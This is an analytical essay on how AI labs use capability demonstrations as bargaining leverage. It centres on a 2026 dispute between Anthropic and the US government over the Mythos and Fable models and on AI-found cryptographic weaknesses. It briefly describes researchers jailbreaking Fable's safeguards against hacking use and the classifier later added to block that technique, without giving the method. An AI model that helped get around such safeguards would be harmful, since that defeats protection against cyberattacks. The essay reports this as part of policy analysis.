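Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, studied the trade-off in revealing military capabilities that work only while they are secret. A state must reveal such a capability to impress its enemy, but the enemy may then find a countermeasure. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it isn't unique and the enemy may struggle to counter it.

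Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe Cold War capabilities that the United States hid, revealed or partly revealed. It allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, which it kept secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had been listening to their air-defence radio. It could get similar intelligence from other sources, and changing the whole radio system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union. With stealth aircraft, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked but misled it about how.

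A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, is like CANOPY WING because engineers can repair it once Larkfield describes it. But the model can still look for other flaws, so Larkfield can prove the model's ability with a flaw that has already been repaired. The main threat to that ability is a rival with an equally good model.

A capability can also look stronger or weaker than it is. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, in plain view. American ships kept missiles inside the hull and looked weaker, although they were better. A lab that shows officials a dramatic simulated attack may likewise impress them more than a lab with a better model but dull test results.

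### Where a company differs from a state

A lab is subject to the law of the state it bargains with. Fearon contrasts relations between countries, where no higher authority can punish the use of force, with life inside a well-ordered state, where the government can. A lab negotiating with its own government is bargaining with that authority, which may be able to change the law, refuse a licence or order the lab to provide access.

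Courts can also protect the lab by enforcing its contracts and restraining the government. Compulsion has limits too, because, as Schelling observed, brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. A government might seize a copy of Larkfield's model, but it would still want the company's engineers to adapt and repair the model and build the next one. This is why compelled access was worth only 60 in the example, compared with 160 for a willing deal.

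The other major difference is that a lab sells what it demonstrates. A missile can deter an enemy without leaving its silo, but a model that nobody may use brings in no sales and gives competitors time to catch up. A state can hide its most unusual weapon until a war, but for a lab, an unusual capability is the one most likely to win good terms. If Larkfield had hidden its own, it would have got 45 instead of 85. Larkfield's customer will also soon find out whether the demonstration was honest, whereas states don't usually sell a secret weapon to the country they want to impress with it.

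### Four routes to leverage

A demonstration can give a lab leverage by making the lab indispensable, revealing a danger the lab can protect people from, making a threat to withhold the model more serious, or winning allies on the other side. A lab may use several of these at once, but they have different weaknesses.

A lab becomes indispensable when a customer can't easily replace it, either because no other model is good enough or because the customer has already trained its staff and built its systems around the lab's model. Suppose a rival's model would be worth 70 to the government, but switching would cost 40. The government's no-deal payoff falls to 30, so Larkfield gets 75 instead of 55. A careful customer will anticipate this and pay to keep a second supplier, even one it rarely uses.

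A lab that reveals a danger and then offers protection from it can provide a real service and still gain leverage. Unlike a racketeer who sells a shop owner protection from his own threats, Larkfield didn't write the faulty water-treatment software, and the public is safer if someone repairs it, although models like Larkfield's may also help attackers find such flaws. The disclosure still raises the price the government will pay for the model.

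Larkfield could give away the details of every flaw it has found. If repairing them brought the government's no-deal payoff back up to 30, Larkfield's share would fall from 85 to 75. That is still far above the original 45, because the government would want the model to find future flaws. A lab can therefore disclose a great deal and keep most of its bargaining power. Larkfield's leverage shrinks if the government can find the next flaws without it.

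A threat to withhold something is strongest when the other side depends on it completely. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes how French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which had no other source of supplies, would get no more from the United States until it left. The threat worked, and no shots were fired.

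Few labs have that much control over a customer. Withholding a model also costs the lab money, so the threat is most believable if other customers would replace the lost income, or if the lab would refuse anyway on principle. Schelling treats a statement that one would refuse anyway as simply telling the other side about one's incentives. Such a statement can still change the terms, as a refusal might have done in Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026. A contract may also make access depend on a capability, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did through a clause on artificial general intelligence. But refusing an important customer may persuade a government that compelling the lab is worth the drawbacks.

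A lab can win allies inside a government or large company because the people there rarely all agree. Holmes notes that states can use displays of military strength to recruit partners and weaken a rival's alliances. A lab can do something similar by giving one agency early access. If the national cyber agency comes to rely on Larkfield's model, it may oppose a defence ministry that wants to force the company to hand the model over. If the agency succeeded in ruling out compulsion, Larkfield's share would rise from 52.5 to 85 without any improvement in the model. But the agency may have less influence than the ministry, and the same demonstration may convince other officials that no private company should control such a system.

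## Did Mythos strengthen Anthropic's hand against the US government?

Mythos probably strengthened Anthropic's position with the White House and civilian agencies for about two months in 2026, but it didn't change the Pentagon's terms. When Anthropic announced in April that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, the company was already fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its Claude models. Several agencies soon wanted Mythos, although the president had ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products. In June, however, the government feared the same hacking ability and imposed controls that forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. As of December, the Pentagon still excludes the company from military work.

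### The two limits in dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both limits in a blog post on 26 February. He argued that AI wasn't yet good enough to control such weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with the technology. The Pentagon thought the two categories were too vague and didn't want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out.

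Anthropic had considerable leverage before anyone outside the company was discussing Mythos. The military had used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and had built it into highly sensitive systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). At the height of the dispute, a defence official said the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good" (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, April 2026).

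The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from specified defence work. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as something the military must get rid of and the second as something it can't do without. If negotiations failed, a designation would leave Anthropic worse off by driving away customers, while compulsion would leave the government better off by giving it access without an agreement.

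Amodei's blog post made it harder for Anthropic to back down, much as the union leaders in Schelling's example limited their own room to compromise by stirring up their members before wage talks. Axios reports that the post infuriated defence officials, who thought Amodei was appealing to employees upset about Venezuela and to engineers at rival labs. Their suspicion is weak evidence of what Amodei intended, but it suggests they understood that publicity could spread Anthropic's refusal to other companies.

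The talks failed on 27 February. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond what a designation requires. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

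Within hours OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and by late April Google had signed one too. Both companies accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but say their agreements respect the two limits Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon now had substitutes for Claude, so it had less to lose by refusing Anthropic's terms.

In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. More than 200 investors had put over $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in February. Axios describes this money as at risk, which gave Anthropic a reason to settle, but does not report that investors demanded the company give way.

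### The thaw in April

On 7 April, 39 days after the talks collapsed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials were alarmed that the model could find unknown flaws even in open-source code that human experts had examined for decades, and could combine several into a working attack without help. Anthropic coordinated with US national security agencies and said it wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers gained similar tools.

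Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the government's response, largely because such attacks could threaten the financial system. US officials warned the banks that month. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Bessent also worked with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to bring Anthropic back into talks with the government. The two met Amodei on 17 April, and both sides called the meeting productive.

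By then several agencies had asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. One administration official told Axios there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. The official said the Department of Energy worries about a Chinese attack on the power grid and doesn't care about Anthropic's refusal to help with weapons. Civilian agencies could therefore accept Anthropic's terms without giving up anything they wanted.

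A second official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", then added, "They're succeeding." This is the most direct evidence that the disclosure gave Anthropic leverage. The official disliked what the company was doing and had no obvious reason to flatter it, but was anonymous and may have exaggerated its influence to alarm colleagues who were warming to it.

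Later in April the White House began drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* called the plan a way to "save face and bring em back in". The National Security Agency, the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, was already using Mythos. Other parts of the department still had Claude under an older contract, without the latest updates. Both sides considered that contract's terms too restrictive.

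None of the draft guidance was final at the end of April, when Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked closely with officials on this approach for ten weeks, which would put the start at about 21 April, four days after the meeting with Wiles and Bessent. The designation stayed in force throughout this period.

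Mythos wasn't the only reason for the thaw. The first official also told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to, so much of the demand probably predated Mythos. Anthropic could still do business with the rest of the government while the court cases continued. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on Mythos: agencies look for exceptions when they don't want to be bound by another department's failed negotiation.

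These explanations account for the agencies' interest better than for the White House's change of direction. Earlier in the dispute, the White House had considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. A few weeks after the Mythos announcement, it was drafting a way to bring the company back. Even Michael, one of Anthropic's harshest critics in the administration, treated the model as a special case. In a May CNBC interview, recounted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and repairing flaws, and said the whole government was handling it. The evidence best fits the view that Mythos made an existing demand much more urgent and gave officials who wanted a truce a reason to offer one.

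### The June shutdown

The improvement depended partly on officials trusting Anthropic to decide who could use Mythos. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access, many of them overseas, and the government approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Some news accounts named the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any ties to China.

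The Post reported that the growing list damaged trust, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release. The NSA had found Mythos useful, but it also wanted to restrict who else could have it. The same capability that makes a customer want to buy a model can also make it want to control the seller.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested that he tell Bessent.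 Jassy did so that day, and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other labs' models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't describe the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) includes Sacks's account and a Politico report that Amodei argued on several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Both accounts could be largely true, since an executive who thinks a flaw is minor may well refuse to withdraw a product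 over it.

They also disagree about what the government had agreed to beforehand. One source close to the company told Axios that officials had known about the release and hadn't objected. Axios also reported a stronger claim from Anthropic's side, that the government had explicitly approved the release after joint testing.

That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export rules can treat giving someone access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

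### The legal and technical case for the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The department can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

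The department stretched both powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which it would hardly need if it already had that authority. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the department often sends such letters to chip companies, but they normally concern specific customers in China or elsewhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

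Anthropic also disputed the technical case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. When it later repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. These were Anthropic's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and reached a similar view. She said Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Other security experts wrote to the administration that competing models had the same weakness. A US official said the government had run its own tests before acting.

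Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that the underlying model was exceptionally dangerous, and now had to persuade them that this use of it was ordinary. The two claims are consistent, because a jailbreak may expose only a small part of what a model can do. But given Anthropic's earlier warnings, officials who couldn't tell how much the jailbreak exposed had reason to doubt that the use was ordinary.

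### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they argued that the company had already solved the problem. Specialists at the NSA and at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, disagreed and asked for more changes. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

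The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask the main model to do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers bore part of the burden of the settlement.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing for joint research, and help write an industry-wide security standard. Not all of this was a new concession, since some of it was a continuation of testing that had been going on for nearly two years. Anthropic had also long supported giving the government power to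 block unsafe releases, if the process was transparent and applied equally to all labs.

The government had the stronger hand because the shutdown left Anthropic badly off without a deal. Each day without an agreement kept the company's best models off the market while its competitors went on selling theirs. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Investors would have been wary of a company whose products the government could switch off at any time. One US official said Anthropic came to understand that it had to be on the government's side to succeed. But the shutdown hurt the government too, in part by angering allies whose companies and hospitals had lost access overnight. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's contract terms.

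### Did Anthropic's warnings make the order easier to justify?

Critics soon argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Girnus accused Anthropic of writing the legal case against itself through its branding.

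Mayer Brown's analysis gives the argument some support. The firm concluded that the hacking abilities reported for these models gave the department a factual basis in the public record for finding a risk from foreign military intelligence. Much of that record came from Anthropic. An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. Officials were therefore singling out Anthropic's models for the quality the company had emphasised in April.

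It is harder to show that the order wouldn't have happened if Anthropic had been quieter. The government had tested Fable before release and some agencies had used Mythos, so officials had other ways to learn what the underlying model could do. Amazon's report was the immediate cause of the order, and the dispute over the access list had already led the NSA to ask for controls. A lab that briefed the government privately and said nothing in public might have faced the same order, although officials would have found it harder to explain publicly.

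Hostility from the Pentagon dispute is another possible cause. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Later events fit caution somewhat better. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, even though it was on much better terms with the administration. But OpenAI cooperated with a request, whereas Anthropic received a legal order with penalties.

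Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. The disclosure theory described earlier predicts the same for any lab that expects a very high score to bring restrictions. The order seems to have had the opposite effect on Anthropic, at least on paper, since the company promised to show officials more, and sooner.

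### The dispute in December 2026

The settlement over Fable improved Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department but not with the Pentagon. In early September, Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Michael wrote that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

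The courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the one made under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

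The appeals court majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after installing it. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could send updates. They also held that the law doesn't require malice, and that the Pentagon had acted because the negotiations failed rather than because Anthropic spoke out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor that is honest and open about its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

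On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it in November, arguing partly from Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration filed its opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

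Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael also claimed that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but a senior Pentagon official who publicly criticises Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying the switch went well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the gap on features those systems lacked rather than on the models.

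Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that estimate (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). The company's share prospectus listed the dispute among the risks to investors (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). But its initial public offering on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion. The next day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't allow the military uses that the Pentagon needs.

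Both sides can therefore manage better without a deal than before. The Pentagon has several other suppliers, and Anthropic has plenty of money from elsewhere. In Nash's terms, their no-deal payoffs have risen so much that an agreement may offer little extra to divide, which helps explain why neither has moved. Anthropic still works with other parts of the administration. It was among the companies that met officials on 3 December to discuss how to carry out an agreement on AI safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

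### Which links are documented

The three-part test for leverage has to be applied to Mythos separately for the Pentagon and for the rest of the government, because they wanted different things from Anthropic.

| Part of the test | White House and civilian agencies, April to early June | Pentagon, April to December |
|---|---|---|
| Were terms still open? | Yes, documented: agencies were asking for access and the White House was negotiating it | Yes, documented: the two limits and the designation remained in dispute |
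| Did Mythos make it more costly to go without a deal? | Yes, according to officials who cited threats to the power grid and other infrastructure | Partly, by inference: the NSA used Mythos, but other labs could replace Claude in most military work |
| Did the terms move? | Yes, documented: talks resumed and the White House drafted guidance to restore access | No: the Pentagon kept the designation and its demand for all lawful uses |
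| Did Mythos cause the movement? | Probably: one official said so, but agencies already wanted Claude | There was no movement to explain |

A comparison with another lab would strengthen the evidence that Mythos improved Anthropic's position. If a second company without a model like Mythos had refused the Pentagon's terms and the White House had excluded it, Mythos would be the likely reason Anthropic was treated differently. No such company exists, because OpenAI and Google both signed.

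Anthropic's intentions are less clear than the effects. The official who complained of fear tactics was describing how the company used Mythos once it was public, not claiming that it built or announced the model to win the dispute. No source shows that Anthropic chose 7 April with the Pentagon in mind. Anthropic had a motive to announce something impressive because it had just lost its military business, but it also had a reason to move quickly because it had just discovered software problems that would take engineers thousands of hours to fix. Internal messages about the release date could help settle the question, but none have become public.

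## Who decides what is revealed when national security is involved?

American labs still formally decide what to reveal, but by late 2026 the US government was influencing both what the leading labs disclosed and which models they released, mostly through requests with little legal backing. The clearest example began when OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government privately. The public found out between 2 and 5 December, through a series of partial statements that did not make clear which systems were at risk.

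### From voluntary tests to requests

Labs can share sensitive results through CAISI, whose agreements with major US labs allow the pre-release and classified testing described earlier. But labs take part by choice, and CAISI can't demand a model or block a release. The process that the executive order of 2 June set up was also voluntary.

Later that month, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied. The request was voluntary, but the news broke on 25 June, while export controls were still keeping Anthropic's newest models from the public. A lab may find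 it hard to refuse such a request just after seeing a competitor receive an order.

By August the government had moved beyond requests, and officials called in executives from the largest developers to tell them it would review new models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The reviews would check that nobody could use a model to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. In October a presidential task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

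The NSA may have more influence than these public steps suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime. The article relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify the models, so outsiders can't judge whether the government had good reasons. If the report is right, a lab's silence is also harder to interpret, because a model that never appears may have disappointed or frightened its developer, or officials may have objected to it.

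### The attack that Anthropic published

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a much larger number. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve that problem, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Well before December, the government already wanted organisations to adopt them. In June the president ordered a faster switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable federal systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

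Two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal Claude model. One described a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice these standards use. Anthropic had already shared the results with the US government and, on 16 November, with several outside cryptographers.

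Those cryptographers belonged to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published its conclusions in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The lattices in the standards consist of k blocks of size n. If k stays fixed, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, which is far slower than cryptographers had expected. Ignoring constants, if an attack took 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the work by 2²⁵⁶. If it took n to the power log₂ n steps, the same doubling would multiply the work by only about 131,000, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹.

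The constants are enormous. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. The new attack is therefore much slower than older ones, which are already impractical. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the existing systems far more easily.

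Anyone with the expertise can check these papers, which made the disclosure very open, but the days before it were much less orderly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 27 November that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming, though it wouldn't endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website, which set off more speculation, and then said the post wasn't an announcement. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

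Hours before the papers appeared, two Democratic members of Congress requested a classified briefing with both labs and several agencies on whether AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

### The discovery that nobody published

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems, which handle intelligence and military command, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use, and called the danger "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread" threat.

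The two statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict. According to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a spy intercepts a message today that has to stay secret for 20 years, and the code becomes breakable in 10, the spy can read it even if the sender upgrades next month. That is serious for an intelligence agency and much less so for someone buying shoes online. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow.

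Few readers could have worked this out at the time, because the obvious explanation was Anthropic's paper from two days earlier. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who guessed that either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind the older codes, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. The first would be a reason to adopt the new standards quickly, while the second might make people hesitate.

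That evening, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Apple, publicly backed the government's advice. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, moved its upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that the company couldn't give all the details yet (LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*). The new deadline is better evidence than his post that the warning had substance, because rushing an upgrade is expensive and a company that thought the warning was empty would have little reason to do it.

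On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that a discovery had been made and called it "new" and "valid". According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he said it concerned algorithms in current use but gave no specifics. His confirmation is more credible than a lab's own claim, because the centre has a reputation to protect and isn't selling a model. But the public still has to trust officials about mathematics that outsiders cannot examine.

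The same day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this. The Financial Times reported that unpublished findings, not the lattice papers, had prompted the NSA's warning.

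On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic finally gave their own account in a joint statement. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies would finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

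The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. VandeHei's sources said that the private conversations began in the summer and that Google had also reported progress, though less. They also said the labs hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The sources' account is more alarming than the joint statement but doesn't contradict it.

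By 6 December, different audiences knew very different amounts:

| Audience | What they had learned | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and CAISI | The labs' findings, reported in private | Warn others, ask for limits on the research or study the weaknesses for their own use |
| Britain's cyber agency | Enough to call a discovery new and valid | Support the American warning without explaining it |
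| Cloudflare | A briefing that it couldn't fully share | Bring forward its own upgrade |
| Most other companies and the public | That some codes in use have weaknesses which the post-quantum standards don't share | Upgrade, without knowing which systems to fix first |

An attacker could learn from the advice itself that there was a weakness to find and roughly where to look. Post-quantum standards replace older public-key methods such as RSA, so telling everyone to adopt them suggests that the weakness lies somewhere among those methods.

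### Who gained and who paid

The labs had good reasons to disclose the discovery. They could take credit for warning people, and finding something new in such a well-studied field was impressive evidence of what their models could do. Staying silent also protected them, because it kept a dangerous method from criminals and avoided drawing attention to a capability that might bring new controls. But each lab worried that the other would announce first. A joint statement removed that worry by letting them share the credit and the blame.

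The NSA faced a sharper conflict, because an agency that breaks codes could benefit for years from a weakness its targets don't know about. The Cold War cases described earlier suggest that a state will usually hide a capability that an enemy can easily counter. Here the countermeasure already existed, but adopting it everywhere would take years. The NSA still urged people to upgrade, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It probably thought the danger of others exploiting the weakness outweighed the benefit of exploiting it itself. The timing also shows that the agency, rather than the labs, decided when the public would first hear about the unpublished discovery.

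The confusion harmed other people. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Cryptocurrencies were especially sensitive because their owners prove ownership with digital signatures, which depend on the kind of mathematics in question. Researchers had correctly said on 1 December that Anthropic's lattice work didn't threaten Bitcoin, but this gave investors no information about the unpublished discovery the NSA raised a day later.

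A vague warning can harm people who would be unaffected by a precise one. Suppose a flaw will halve the value of one of five equally valuable assets. If investors know which one, it falls by 50 per cent and the other four keep their value. If they don't know, all five fall by 10 per cent. The total loss is the same, but anyone who sells a sound asset before the flawed one is identified loses money unnecessarily. Naming the algorithm would have prevented this, but it would also have helped attackers.

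### Should the labs have stopped?

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic defended the research by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her claim has some support because two labs found weaknesses separately, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

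American intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. Whether the research helps then depends on how long the labs can keep it secret. Suppose a country would finish upgrading in five years without a warning and in three with one, and that an adversary would find the weakness unaided in four. The labs' discovery saves the country a year of exposure. But if the adversary steals the result after one year, the country is exposed for two years instead of one. The labs' case therefore depends on their security, which outsiders can't inspect.

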